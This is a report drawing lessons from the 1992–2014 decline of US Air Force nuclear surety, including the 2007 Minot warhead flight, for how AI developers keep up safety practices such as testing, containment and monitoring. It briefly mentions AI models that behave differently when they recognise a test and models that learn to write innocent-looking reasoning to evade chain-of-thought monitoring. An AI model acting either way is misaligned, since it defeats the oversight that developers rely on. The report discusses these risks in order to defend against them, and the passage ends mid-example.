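# Keeping safety practices alive in AI organisations: lessons from the decline of US Air Force nuclear surety

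## Nuclear surety and how the Air Force's declined

Nuclear surety is the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. The US Air Force holds the land-based missiles and bombers in the American nuclear arsenal (the Navy holds the third part, the submarines), and between 1992 and 2014 it let many of its surety practices decay. A practice decayed when it stayed in a checklist or regulation but people gradually stopped doing it, or did it without the care that made it useful. No weapon detonated, but the Air Force suffered a series of embarrassing failures, and the officials who investigated them blamed how it organised, rewarded and tested the people who did the work. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, also rely on people to keep up precautions against rare and severe harms, and might lose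 those precautions in a similar way.

### What surety covers, and why it is hard to sustain

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes two requirements. A weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which contains the department's current rules, sets four standards for the "never" requirement. The people in charge of the weapons must prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without proper orders, prevent arming or launch by mistake, and prevent unauthorised physical or digital access. The rules define "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur.

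Part of nuclear surety is engineering. Before a weapon receives its enabling signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any credible accident. Designers meet these limits largely with passive parts, which keep working whether or not anyone is paying attention. Examples are a switch that opens only to one unique coded signal and a component that fails early in a fire or crash, leaving the weapon inert.

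The rest of surety depends on people. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to detect an incorrect act. Crews verify what is inside a missile before they move it, commanders screen staff for reliability, and inspectors visit. This report calls any such barrier, check or rule a safeguard. The safeguards that decayed were those that depended on people.

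Surety practices are hard to keep up because when they work, nothing happens. James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, led the best-known inquiry into the Air Force's problems, the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management. In his covering letter to its 2008 report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission*, he pointed to the paradox that the country creates a nuclear deterrent in the hope of never using it in combat. The difficulty is sharper for surety, because over ten years a squadron that verifies every missile and one that skips the verification can both end up with no accidents. Skipping saves time every day, and if an accident does result, it will probably happen when someone else is in charge.

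Senior leaders are no better placed to notice. Outside reviewers told the Department of Defense (2014) that the figures leaders traditionally watched (submarines on patrol, missiles on alert, bombers and crews ready) gave them little idea of the strain on the force. Crews made up for shortages of parts and qualified colleagues by working harder, so the figures still looked good and leaders concluded that conditions were good or at least acceptable.

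The *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Secretary of Defense, describes how the bomber force worked during the Cold War. Its people knew that if they succeeded they would never deliver a weapon, but they organised all their work around being able to deliver one if deterrence failed. By 2007 most of those who handled bomber weapons, from storage crews to aircrews, had never stood nuclear alert. They had come to see the handling of live warheads as an exercise in taking some weapons out, loading them on a B-52, unloading them and putting them back. Yet the Air Force was short of useful exercises, meaning rehearsals or tests that make a safeguard operate when no real threat is present.

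### Chronology, 1992 to 2014

In June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Air Force abolished Strategic Air Command, the single organisation that had run its nuclear bombers and missiles. It divided the forces among three commands whose main missions were not nuclear. The bombers had come off daily alert in September 1991. Inspections of units' readiness for nuclear operations stopped in the early 1990s, and the Air Force did not resume them until March 1996.

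In 1995 an advisory committee warned the Department of Defense that its remaining nuclear bomber experience would not last long unless it was deliberately renewed. In 1998 a task force urged the department to sharply reverse the decline in the value it placed on nuclear expertise. After the Minot incident, the Defense Science Board reviewed these papers and concluded that the department had received credible reports of decline for at least a decade and had done little that was effective or lasting.

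The first of the failures that later made headlines happened in August 2006, when the US military sent Taiwan four nose-cone fuzes for nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. The mistake went unnoticed for over a year. The fuzes contained no nuclear material. According to Randolph's *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*, they had left an Air Force missile base in Wyoming for a warehouse in Utah in March 2005, and Taiwanese authorities told the Americans what had arrived. The Pentagon made the error public in March 2008.

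A worse case had already occurred on 30 August 2007, when a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six cruise missiles that nobody had noticed were fitted with nuclear warheads. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, asked Admiral Kirkland Donald to evaluate the system. According to *Gates*, a U.S. Air Force news item on the dismissals that followed, Donald found no "clear, dedicated authority" over the Air Force's nuclear work. He also found a decline in expertise, and he judged that existing controls would have stopped the Taiwan shipment had people followed them. Gates removed the civilian head of the Air Force and its chief of staff.

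In June 2008 Gates appointed Schlesinger's panel, which delivered its first report that September. The panel described an "unambiguous, dramatic, and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission and proposed putting all the nuclear-capable bombers and missiles under one command. It also called for unannounced inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Urges Changes in Air Force Nuke Operations*. Two weeks later the Air Force disciplined six generals and nine colonels over the Taiwan shipment. A second report, in January 2009, extended the criticism to the Department of Defense as a whole. At its launch Schlesinger said he was "quite satisfied, generally" with the Navy, as Gilmore reported in *Nuclear Weapons Management panel recommends changes*.

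The panel had suggested converting the existing Space Command, but the Air Force created a new organisation, Global Strike Command, and activated it on 7 August 2009 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force Global Strike Command*, 2010). The new command took over the missiles that December and the bombers on 1 February 2010 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force Global Strike Command officials assume B-52, B-2 mission*). This put both under one command for the first time since Strategic Air Command ended nearly eighteen years earlier.

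On 15 January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. Investigators had come across the test material while searching airmen's phones in a drugs inquiry (Lowther, *A year later*, 2015). *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force* (U.S. Air Force) put the number of crew members involved at 92. Chuck Hagel, by then Secretary of Defense, ordered one internal and one external review and announced the results of both on 14 November 2014. These were the sixth and seventh reviews since Minot, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Releases Nuclear Reviews* (2014). Hagel conceded that the department had not checked whether the changes made after the earlier reviews worked.

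The internal review remains classified, but the Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) sorts the problems its staff found into three groups. Some had long been known but never addressed. The department had addressed others in ways that made them worse or created new problems. The rest were common knowledge in the field but had never been reported to the leadership.

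These inquiries are limited evidence about causes, because they relied on interviews (over a thousand in 2014) and professional judgement, and nobody measured how much each cause contributed. The panels also had ties to the nuclear force and to each other. General Larry Welch, a former commander of Strategic Air Command, chaired the Defense Science Board's inquiry into Minot and then co-led the outside review of 2014. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The Minot Investigations* that Schlesinger's panel had moved from fixing a handling problem to promoting nuclear weapons, partly because Gates's instructions invited both.

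That complaint has some force, because a reader may reasonably discount the finding a little when former nuclear commanders report that the country undervalues nuclear forces. It matters less for the findings about skipped procedures and missing authority, which hold whatever one thinks the weapons are for. The Defense Science Board expressly declined to debate what they are for, because the country has the weapons and someone has to look after them properly.

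### Four causes an AI developer could share

First, work on nuclear weapons lost prestige within the service, so able people had little reason to choose it. Second, the safeguards were rarely exercised. No event ever put them to use, and Schlesinger's task force found that the rehearsals that might have exposed their weakness were infrequent and involved few units. Third, the nuclear mission had no owner, meaning one senior person or body with that mission as its main job and the authority and budget to maintain it. The fourth cause came largely from efforts to reverse the decline. Leaders demanded zero mistakes in every task, however minor, which the 2014 reviewers called micro-perfection, and some people under that pressure cheated to protect their scores.

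The inquiries named other causes too. The 2014 reviewers described a "say-do gap" between how important leaders said the mission was and how much they supported it, and tied this gap closely to the lack of an owner. The inquiries also repeatedly cited ageing equipment and a shrinking force, but these are problems of a military winding down after a long confrontation and have no obvious counterpart in a fast-growing technology company.

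The Defense Science Board listed eight changes behind the decline, including smaller headquarters, new missions for the same staff, and the demands of wars elsewhere. Its members thought there were good reasons for most of them. The damage came from the changes' combined effect, which no one was in a position to see.

### Safety practices at an AI developer

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build models, very large programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. A training run is the computation that produces those settings, and it takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The developer's software gives the model text to predict or tasks to attempt, scores the output, and adjusts the settings so that the next attempt scores slightly better. Because engineers do not write the resulting abilities themselves, nobody fully knows what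 a new model can do until someone tries it.

An agent is a model that its operators have connected to tools, such as a web browser or command line, and set to pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. It can take a dangerous action itself, whereas a person would still have to carry out a chatbot's dangerous advice.

Five kinds of practice matter most for the comparison:

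- Capability tests before release. Staff or outside testers try to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A complication with no parallel in a warhead is evaluation awareness: the model may recognise that it is under test and behave differently.
- Containment of models under test. Testers run the model on isolated computers with little or no access to the internet, so that a dangerous ability does no damage while they are measuring it.
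- Monitoring of agents. Programs and people read the record of what an agent does, often including its chain of thought (the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer), and step in when something looks wrong.
- Rules about training. These settle what a developer may reward a model for, who must approve a run and when to halt one. A developer might, for instance, forbid its staff to penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, because a model that learned to write innocent-looking reasoning would be harder to monitor.
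- A published safety framework, in which the developer commits itself to testing for certain dangerous capabilities and sets out what it will do when it finds them.

Although much of this is software, in practice it depends on people, which makes it more like the Air Force's custody checks than the coded switches inside a warhead. People have to write the internet filter, decide which agents it covers, read the alerts, and notice when an engineer in a hurry has switched it off. A filter with a gap looks the same as one without until an agent tries the gap.

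### Earlier comparisons

Writers on AI safety have looked to other hazardous industries before, mostly civilian ones such as nuclear power, airlines, hospitals and car manufacturing. They usually argue that audits and standards turn into box-ticking where staff do not care about the outcome, as when car makers cheated on emissions tests. They also argue that checklists and drills sustain a safety culture among people who meet the danger regularly or would suffer from it themselves, whereas the gravest risks from AI are rare, lie in the future, or fall on someone else. For this reason, and because software start-ups prize speed, routines that work in a hospital may not take hold in AI organisations.

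Air Force nuclear crews resembled AI developers in some ways more than surgeons or airline pilots do, because they worked with weapons whose danger they almost never saw. They also once had the kind of safety culture that AI developers are urged to build, so their history is evidence about how an organisation loses one.

No one appears to have explicitly compared AI developers with the Air Force's nuclear forces, so critics have not yet tested the comparison. It is plainly weak in at least one respect, because a stored warhead stays much the same from year to year while AI models change every few months.

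## Minot, 2007: checks that had stopped being carried out

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale. Maintenance staff at Minot removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers then carried some of the missiles south under their wings, in sets of six on mountings called pylons. On 30 August a Barksdale B-52 was due to carry two pylons of missiles without nuclear warheads, but all six missiles on one pylon still had their warheads.

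### The flight, step by step

According to the unclassified synopsis published by the Defense Science Board, the error began with a reasonable change of plan. The movement plan named two pylons, but staff of Minot's munitions maintenance squadron decided to replace one with a pylon whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They entered the change in the movement plan, but it never reached the documents the squadron used for its daily work, which still listed the original pair. As a result, one of the pylons on the daily list had not been prepared for the flight.

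Mistakes in paperwork are common, and the Air Force had checks to catch them. Its procedures required four groups of people, one after another, to establish what was inside the missiles before the bomber left:

- The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, had to check the payload and safety status of every missile inside before anyone did anything else there.
- The convoy crew had to check the payload of the pylon it was about to tow to the aircraft.
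- The crew chief, who looked after the aircraft on the ground, had to check the payloads before accepting the load.
- The aircrew had to check every missile on both pylons before accepting the aircraft.

The breakout crew did not check the missiles as the procedure required, and did not notice that a pylon on its work sheet still held live warheads. The convoy crew, the crew chief and the aircrew did not carry out their own checks either. The bomber flew to Barksdale in Louisiana, where ground staff removed the pylons. Barksdale's convoy crew then followed the procedure and found the warheads.

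Nothing suggests that the Barksdale crew had better information than the crews at Minot. They presumably expected inert missiles too, and found the warheads because they checked anyway. The written procedure would therefore have caught the mistake before take-off if any one of the four groups at Minot had followed it.

The Air Force's own investigators blamed "a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision, and leadership". Indiscipline certainly contributed, but it does not explain why four groups, one after another, failed in the same way. The checks had been deteriorating for years. The Defense Science Board's panel interviewed other breakout, convoy and load crews, as well as other aircrews, and found that they too were confused about what the procedures required.

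### How each check had worn down

The breakout crew's check of the storage building should take about 45 minutes, and all other work should wait until it is finished. To save time, breakout and convoy crews had got into the habit of working at the same time. In this case they were connecting the trailer to the tow vehicle before the check was finished. Anyone who found a problem then would have had to stop a job in progress, which is harder than not letting it start.

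Live and inert cruise missiles look the same from outside, and the rules allowed crews to keep both in one building if they marked the inert pylons in a readily visible way. Crews had once put placards on several sides of a pylon and orange cones around it. But the board's panel could find no written directive describing the marking, and at Minot the practice shrank to an 8-by-10-inch sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. Because crews marked the inert missiles, the only visible sign that a pylon was live was that it had no sheet of paper.

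Crews had also once kept a formal record of custody. Whenever bomber weapons passed from one group to another, staff physically verified the serial numbers, recorded them and signed a document. The Air Force dropped this requirement for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of its land-based missiles, because those warheads routinely left the base for their launch sites, while bomber weapons moved only around the base for exercises. This reasoning no longer held once bombers began ferrying cruise missiles between bases, because a live weapon could then leave by mistake. Dropping the signature also meant that no one person was answerable for having looked, and that a skipped check left no trace.

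The checklists still told breakout crews and aircrews to "verify" which payload was installed, but some of the people the panel interviewed did not take that to mean a physical check. Someone who read the word that way could honestly tick the item after consulting a work sheet, and in this case the work sheet was wrong.

The panel pointed out that a single checklist applied to every nuclear-capable cruise missile, whatever people thought was inside. It was responding to the most natural excuse for skipping the checks, that the crews believed no nuclear weapons were involved. Crews who check only when they expect a warhead also defeat the purpose of checking, because they will miss any warhead that is there by mistake.

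These changes had come about without adequate review above the wing, the unit that operates a base's bombers. Nobody at a higher headquarters had weighed the minutes saved against the risk. The panel also found confusion over who could authorise moving a weapon out of the storage area.

Four checks may give much less protection if the crews can share a false belief, as an illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each check misses 1% of errors and the checks are independent, so that a lapse by one crew makes a lapse by another no more likely. The chance that all four miss the same error is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100 million. Now suppose that in one move out of every thousand, all four crews share a false belief, such as "these missiles are inert", so none of them looks inside. The four checks then fail together about once in every thousand moves, which is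 100,000 times as often as when they were independent.

Making each check ten times as reliable would still leave the joint failure rate at about one in a thousand, and so would adding a fifth crew with the same belief. Testing the crews separately would not reveal the problem either, because the shared belief would raise each crew's miss rate only from 1% to about 1.1%.

Nobody knows the real rates at Minot, but the pattern fits, because all the crews were moving a pylon that the daily documents listed as ready to fly. Requiring somebody to examine the object and record what is there protects against a false belief that everyone shares. The Defense Science Board's recommendations included bringing back serial-number checks of this kind, with a signature at every handover, and storing live weapons apart from inert missiles so that crews would be less likely to confuse the two.

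### Why nobody noticed

Habits like these should come to light when a unit rehearses its whole mission or when inspectors watch it work. The Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, Schlesinger's panel, found that the Air Force had not held a large end-to-end exercise of its nuclear forces since Bulwark Bronze in 1995. Many units got waivers from smaller exercises because they were busy with conventional operations. The course for new B-52 crews covered the nuclear mission in only one simulator session, with no flying, and its instructors were not qualified for nuclear work.

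The Air Force ran two kinds of nuclear inspection. Surety inspections, which tested whether a unit followed the safety and security rules, took place at least every 18 months. Readiness inspections, which tested whether the unit could carry out its nuclear mission, could be up to five years apart.

Suppose a unit has a readiness inspection exactly every five years, and its people arrive at a steady rate and stay for three years. Anyone who arrives in the first two of those five years will leave before the next inspection, so 40% of the people who pass through the unit never see one. If the interval were three years, the longest that Schlesinger's panel was willing to accept, everyone would see one.

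The readiness inspections were also undemanding, sometimes requiring a unit to prepare only one aircraft. General Welch, who had led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, told senators in February 2008 that the inspections' scope had become "too thin" to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

Units also knew when most inspections were coming. Under Strategic Air Command, inspectors had arrived with less than an hour's warning. By 2008 the Air Force had replaced almost all such visits with scheduled ones, and units fell into a cycle of preparing hard and then relaxing. Even the inspections it still called "no-notice" came with 72 hours' warning.

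Some in the Air Force told Schlesinger's panel that a unit can do little to prepare for an inspection in 72 hours. That may be true of deep problems, such as a shortage of trained people, but crews could easily have avoided the lapses at Minot for a day. A crew that knows inspectors are coming can put out the cones and wait the full 45 minutes before towing.

Across the Air Force's inspection staffs, average experience in nuclear jobs fell from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 years in 2007, and a typical team might borrow up to half its members from other organisations. But the pass rate in surety inspections rose, from five of the ten units inspected in 2003 to all eighteen in fiscal years 2006 and 2007. The Minot flight took place a month before the end of fiscal year 2007.

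The numbers are small, and some units may really have improved. But a perfect pass rate in the year of the Air Force's worst known lapse in weapons custody is more a reason to doubt the inspections than to trust the units. Schlesinger's panel reviewed twenty years of these results and wrote that "something is clearly wrong". Commanders told the panel they were shocked to learn that people had not been following technical orders. The panel was unimpressed, because the commanders' own staffs and inspectors were supposed to check this. After 2008 the Air Force inspected far more, which caused other problems.

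### Why people miss what they rarely see

Stricter inspection might have made the Minot crews check, but they could still have missed the warheads, because even careful searchers tend to miss things that hardly ever appear.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to find targets in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. When half the pictures contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

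Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), had twenty young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, fruit and birds. Ten of them had to stand by their first answer. They missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 4% of the tools when tools were common and 10% when they were rare, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with only ten people. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare tool but had pressed "absent" too quickly, out of habit.

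Rarity also appears to affect people who work slowly. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, against under three seconds per picture in their own experiment, and that a 2003 radiology study had found no significant effect of rarity. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, spreading them out so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. The specialists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday practice than in that session.

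Extremely rare items may be missed even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found items that appeared more than 1% of the time on 92% of occasions, but found those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time on only 27%.

The broadest summary of this research, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change. Professionals showed the shift about as much as novices.

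Caruso and colleagues also gave reasons for caution about the size of the shift. It was larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. Few real jobs do this, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem elsewhere. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a common sign that journals have favoured striking results. The cause remains unsettled. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes instead that searchers who seldom find anything stop paying attention.

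These experiments matter for the remedy, though they do not explain the Minot flight, where most of the failure was not looking at all. Even if the Air Force had persuaded every crew to inspect every missile, a crew that had already looked at a thousand inert missiles would be inclined to see the next one as inert too.

Adding a second checker may help less than expected. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and six failed, including having two people search together. The seventh helped but also raised the number of false alarms. It used short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned after each answer whether they had been right. These results don't bear on the other purposes of two-person rules for nuclear weapons, such as deterring sabotage.

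### Fake threats at airports

Airport security has the same difficulty, because almost no passenger carries a bomb. Airports address this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine's software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener, who does not know which pictures contain a fake, has to flag it, and the system records whether the screener did and gives feedback. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and the airport can measure how many they catch.

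Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require Threat Image Projection. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the European airport they studied caught 88% of the fake threat images.

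The method works only if the fakes look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and by their ratings 34% had a visible flaw or showed something no attacker would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. The rate was highest, at 65%, for fakes the software placed among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for those inside a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws may get better at finding fakes without getting better at finding real bombs.

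Planting targets may also help people find only the kinds of target that were planted. In the letter-search experiments of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), inserting known targets with feedback reduced misses, but the benefit for each target depended on how often that target had been inserted. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), planting cases worked no better than having two people read each image.

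Someone also has to look at the results. GAO (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that in every year it examined, some American airports had failed to send their threat-image scores to the national database of the Transportation Security Administration, the agency that runs airport screening, as its policy required. The causes were incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads. This gap in a programme meant to reveal failing checks went unnoticed in those years, though the agency has since acted on GAO's recommendation.

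Despite these faults, an airport manager could look up when a screener last faced a threat that he or she might have missed, and whether the screener found it. Minot had no such records. An equivalent test there would have been for an inspector to place a dummy warhead in a missile on the inert list, tell nobody, and see which of the four groups noticed. Completed checklists cannot replace such a test, because people can fill them in without looking. In other organisations, including AI developers, a warning sign is that nobody can say when a safeguard last had a real test.

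## After Strategic Air Command: no owner and little prestige

By 2007, the crews at Minot were at the bottom of a long chain of command, and almost nobody near the top had nuclear weapons as a main job. Until 1992, a four-star general, the highest rank in the peacetime Air Force, led Strategic Air Command. He was responsible for the bombers, the tankers that refuelled them, the land-based missiles, and the long-range reconnaissance aircraft. If crews at one base had stopped checking warheads, he would have been responsible for fixing it, and he had few other responsibilities.

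### How three commands came to share the mission

When the Air Force broke up Strategic Air Command, it gave the bombers and reconnaissance aircraft to Air Combat Command, which mostly flew fighters. The tankers went to the command that ran transport aircraft. The missiles spent about a year under Air Combat Command and then moved to Air Force Space Command.

The Air Force had sensible reasons for this. The Soviet Union had collapsed and budgets were falling. After the 1991 Gulf War, Strategic Air Command's own commander admitted that it had not been ready for a conventional war of that size. With bombers and fighters together, one command could supply every kind of combat aircraft, and missile crews and space crews seemed to need similar skills. General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force's chief of staff, thought that any one of the three parts of the nuclear force would deter a rational enemy,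 and called having all three "overinsurance". By 1993 he was describing the B-52 as a "sunset system".

The Air Force foresaw the main danger, that a command built around fighters would give its bombers too little attention. It had earlier moved some transport aircraft and its special operations forces out of such a command because that command had trouble giving them enough attention. To protect the bombers from the same neglect, it placed them under 8th Air Force, a headquarters within Air Combat Command that had run bombers since the Second World War.

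Over the following years the Air Force gave 8th Air Force other jobs, including radar aircraft, intelligence units and the beginnings of a cyber command, and cut its staff. To save more headquarters posts, it moved responsibility for B-52 training, operations and maintenance up to Air Combat Command. The original arrangement had been meant to prevent neglect, but the Defense Science Board concluded that no headquarters above the wing now concentrated on the bombers' nuclear mission.

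US Strategic Command, a separate body with a similar name, might have filled the gap. It plans for nuclear war and would direct both Navy and Air Force forces in one, and this was its only mission when it began in 1992. In 2002 the Department of Defense merged it with the command for military space operations, and it also took on missile defence, surveillance, information operations and several other global tasks. According to the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, Schlesinger's panel, the assumption was that the nuclear mission would continue without attention while the staff set up the new ones. Strategic Command also had no day-to-day control of any B-52s, so it was not watching the bomber force.

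Responsibility for nuclear parts was also split up. In 1995 the government closed the San Antonio depot that had managed the Air Force's nuclear components and divided its work among six other organisations. About 12,000 nuclear-related items went into a system that handled them as ordinary stock. They included the nose-cone assemblies that ended up in Taiwan.

The land-based missiles also changed command, but they kept a headquarters, 20th Air Force, whose wings had no other mission. The Defense Science Board found the missile force still tightly focused in 2007, whereas B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on nuclear work. This suggests that the loss of Strategic Air Command did less damage where a headquarters still worked only on nuclear forces. But a dedicated headquarters did not prevent every failure. Depots that answered to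 other organisations sent missile parts to Taiwan, and missile officers cheated on their exams at Malmstrom.

### From a four-star general to a lieutenant colonel

The Defense Science Board measured the change by identifying the most senior person in each major headquarters whose main daily work was nuclear forces, and comparing 1990 with 2007.

| Headquarters | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force command for the bombers | Four-star general | Colonel |
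| Joint command for nuclear war | Four-star general | Lieutenant colonel or naval equivalent |
| Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officer | General or admiral | Colonel or naval equivalent |
| Air Force headquarters | General | Colonel |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Senate-confirmed official reporting directly to the Secretary | Deputy to an official with several missions, who reported to an under secretary |

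The same four-star general appears in the first two rows because the head of Strategic Air Command held both jobs. By 2007 the headquarters of US Strategic Command had spread its nuclear work across 24 offices. The most senior officer there who worked only on nuclear matters was a lieutenant colonel or naval equivalent, filling a post meant for someone one rank higher.

This measure is crude because it leaves out generals who had nuclear forces among several duties, some of whom surely took those duties seriously. But rank decides who gets a hearing. The colonel at Air Force headquarters worked for a one-star general who also ran space operations, and who reported to a three-star general responsible for all operations. Any request for money or people had to get past both generals, who had other work to fund and staff.

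The Defense Science Board argued that the nuclear work had shrunk much less than the number of warheads, which counts against the view that a smaller force needs fewer generals. The United States was cutting its deployed strategic warheads by about 75%, from over 9,000 in the late 1980s to no more than 2,200 by 2012. But the Air Force's types of nuclear bomber, missile, warhead and related equipment fell by only 35%, from 20 in 1990 to 13 in 2007. Each type needs its own procedures, trained people and test equipment, whether there are a hundred of them or a thousand.

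The same question applies to funding. Schlesinger's panel reported that the budget category for strategic forces fell by roughly 65% after inflation between 1990 and 2007, and judged the reduction in resources disproportionate. Whether it was depends on how the size of the mission is measured. Taken at face value, these figures mean that spending per warhead rose by about 40%, since 35% of the money was left for 25% of the warheads. Spending per type of system fell by nearly half, since 65% of the types remained. These comparisons are rough because the budget category often included non-nuclear forces and the warhead figures cover a slightly different period. The 65% fall shows that the mission shrank, but is weak evidence that anyone neglected it.

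Reports from particular units are better evidence. The Air Force cut one munitions unit's posts for maintaining nuclear weapons from 94 to 33, partly because it had retired a weapon. Its manpower agency later concluded that it had cut too many. A bomber wing had only 67% of the crew chiefs it was supposed to have, so it could not fly about a fifth of its training flights in 2008.

### Three warnings

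The Department of Defense had heard repeatedly that this was happening. In 1995 an advisory committee on nuclear surety found the bomber units still proud and highly competent, but predicted that as officers with nuclear experience moved on, their successors' attitudes would come to reflect the reduced attention from headquarters. Regular readiness inspections did not explicitly cover nuclear work, and the committee thought the wings would conclude that it was a lower priority.

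In 1998 a task force of the Defense Science Board reported a widespread perception in both the Navy and the Air Force that a nuclear career was no longer very promising. It noted that the Air Force's chief of staff had responded to the decline by setting up a directorate for nuclear issues, but that the directorate also had to work on countering other countries' weapons. In 2006, eight months before the flight from Minot, another of the board's task forces called senior attention to nuclear weapons management "minimal at best" and pointed out that Air Force headquarters had no office with "nuclear" in its title.

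According to the Defense Science Board, senior leaders appeared to receive each of these reports well, but the Board left largely unexplained why so little came of them. Some of the reasons are fairly easy to infer. The 1995 report forecast trouble in units it described as excellent, so a busy official had no failure to respond to. The recommendations also went to the people being criticised for inattention. When a mission has no owner, nobody is responsible for carrying out a recommendation to appoint one.

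Leaders also had reason for some scepticism. Two of the three warnings came from the Defense Science Board, and the 1995 committee was the forerunner of the group that later investigated Minot. If nuclear specialists keep saying that they deserve more attention, they will look right whenever something goes wrong. But the 1995 committee's prediction counts in its favour because it was specific, and twelve years later the board found much of what the committee had described.

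### What a nuclear career was worth

Schlesinger's panel found that between 2000 and 2007, bomber navigators with nuclear experience were promoted at rates 4% to 14% below the Air Force average for majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. Their rates were 1% to 14% below those of officers without nuclear experience.

Gaps of this size add up over a career. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear-experienced officers are 4% less likely than their peers to get each of three promotions, to major, lieutenant colonel and colonel. About 12% fewer of them will reach colonel. If the gap is 14% each time, 36% fewer will. An organisation that puts its specialists at a slight disadvantage at every promotion can therefore end up short of senior people who understand the work, even if nobody decided to get rid of them.

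The figures are limited because the panel gave only one specialty as an example, did not say how many officers they covered, and did not compare officers of equal ability. The promotion boards may have been fair if the most able officers had already avoided nuclear jobs, but the gap would still mean that talent was going elsewhere.

Other rules also drew people away from nuclear duty. The Air Force had begun recording overseas deployments in the files that promotion boards read, so people who stayed at home on nuclear duty had a visible gap in theirs. Their leaders encouraged them to volunteer. An airman could do so online without a supervisor's knowledge and be gone for a year, while the unit's reports still listed the post as filled. One B-52 commander described the difference in standing to the Defense Science Board: "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission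 is about operational results."

The problem was still there in 2014, when outside reviewers reported to the Department of Defense that a strong motive for missile officers to do their job well was to get out of it. These officers worked long shifts, called alerts, in underground control centres, ready to launch. A good performer could become an instructor and go from eight alerts a month to two. Many officers also believed, with considerable evidence, that spending less time on alert improved their chances of staying in the missile field.

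Missile officers advanced by doing less of their basic job, but bomber pilots had to do more of theirs. To command a B-52, a co-pilot needed 600 flying hours and at least 60 flights in the aircraft, and an instructor needed 1,200 hours.

### Why prevention earns no credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) gives a more general explanation of why organisations give too few resources to this kind of work. Repenning and Sterman, management scholars at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked why so few companies benefit from well-tested methods of improving quality. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors, and built a model of how managers divide people's time.

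In the model, a team's output equals the hours it works multiplied by its capability, or output per hour. Time spent on maintenance, training and improvement builds capability after a delay, and capability declines if that effort stops. A manager whose team is behind target can ask for more hours of work, which helps at once, or for more improvement, which helps later and may not work. Once the team has no spare hours, extra work has to replace maintenance. Capability then falls, the team slips further behind, and the manager has even more reason to cut maintenance.

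Cutting maintenance is a trap because it works at first. Repenning and Sterman call the interval before the damage shows a "grace period". An example with invented numbers shows how this period can mislead. A team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and 8 on maintenance, and makes 10 units per production hour, or 320 a week. Eight hours of maintenance is just enough to keep the team's capability steady, and without any, capability falls by 2% a week.

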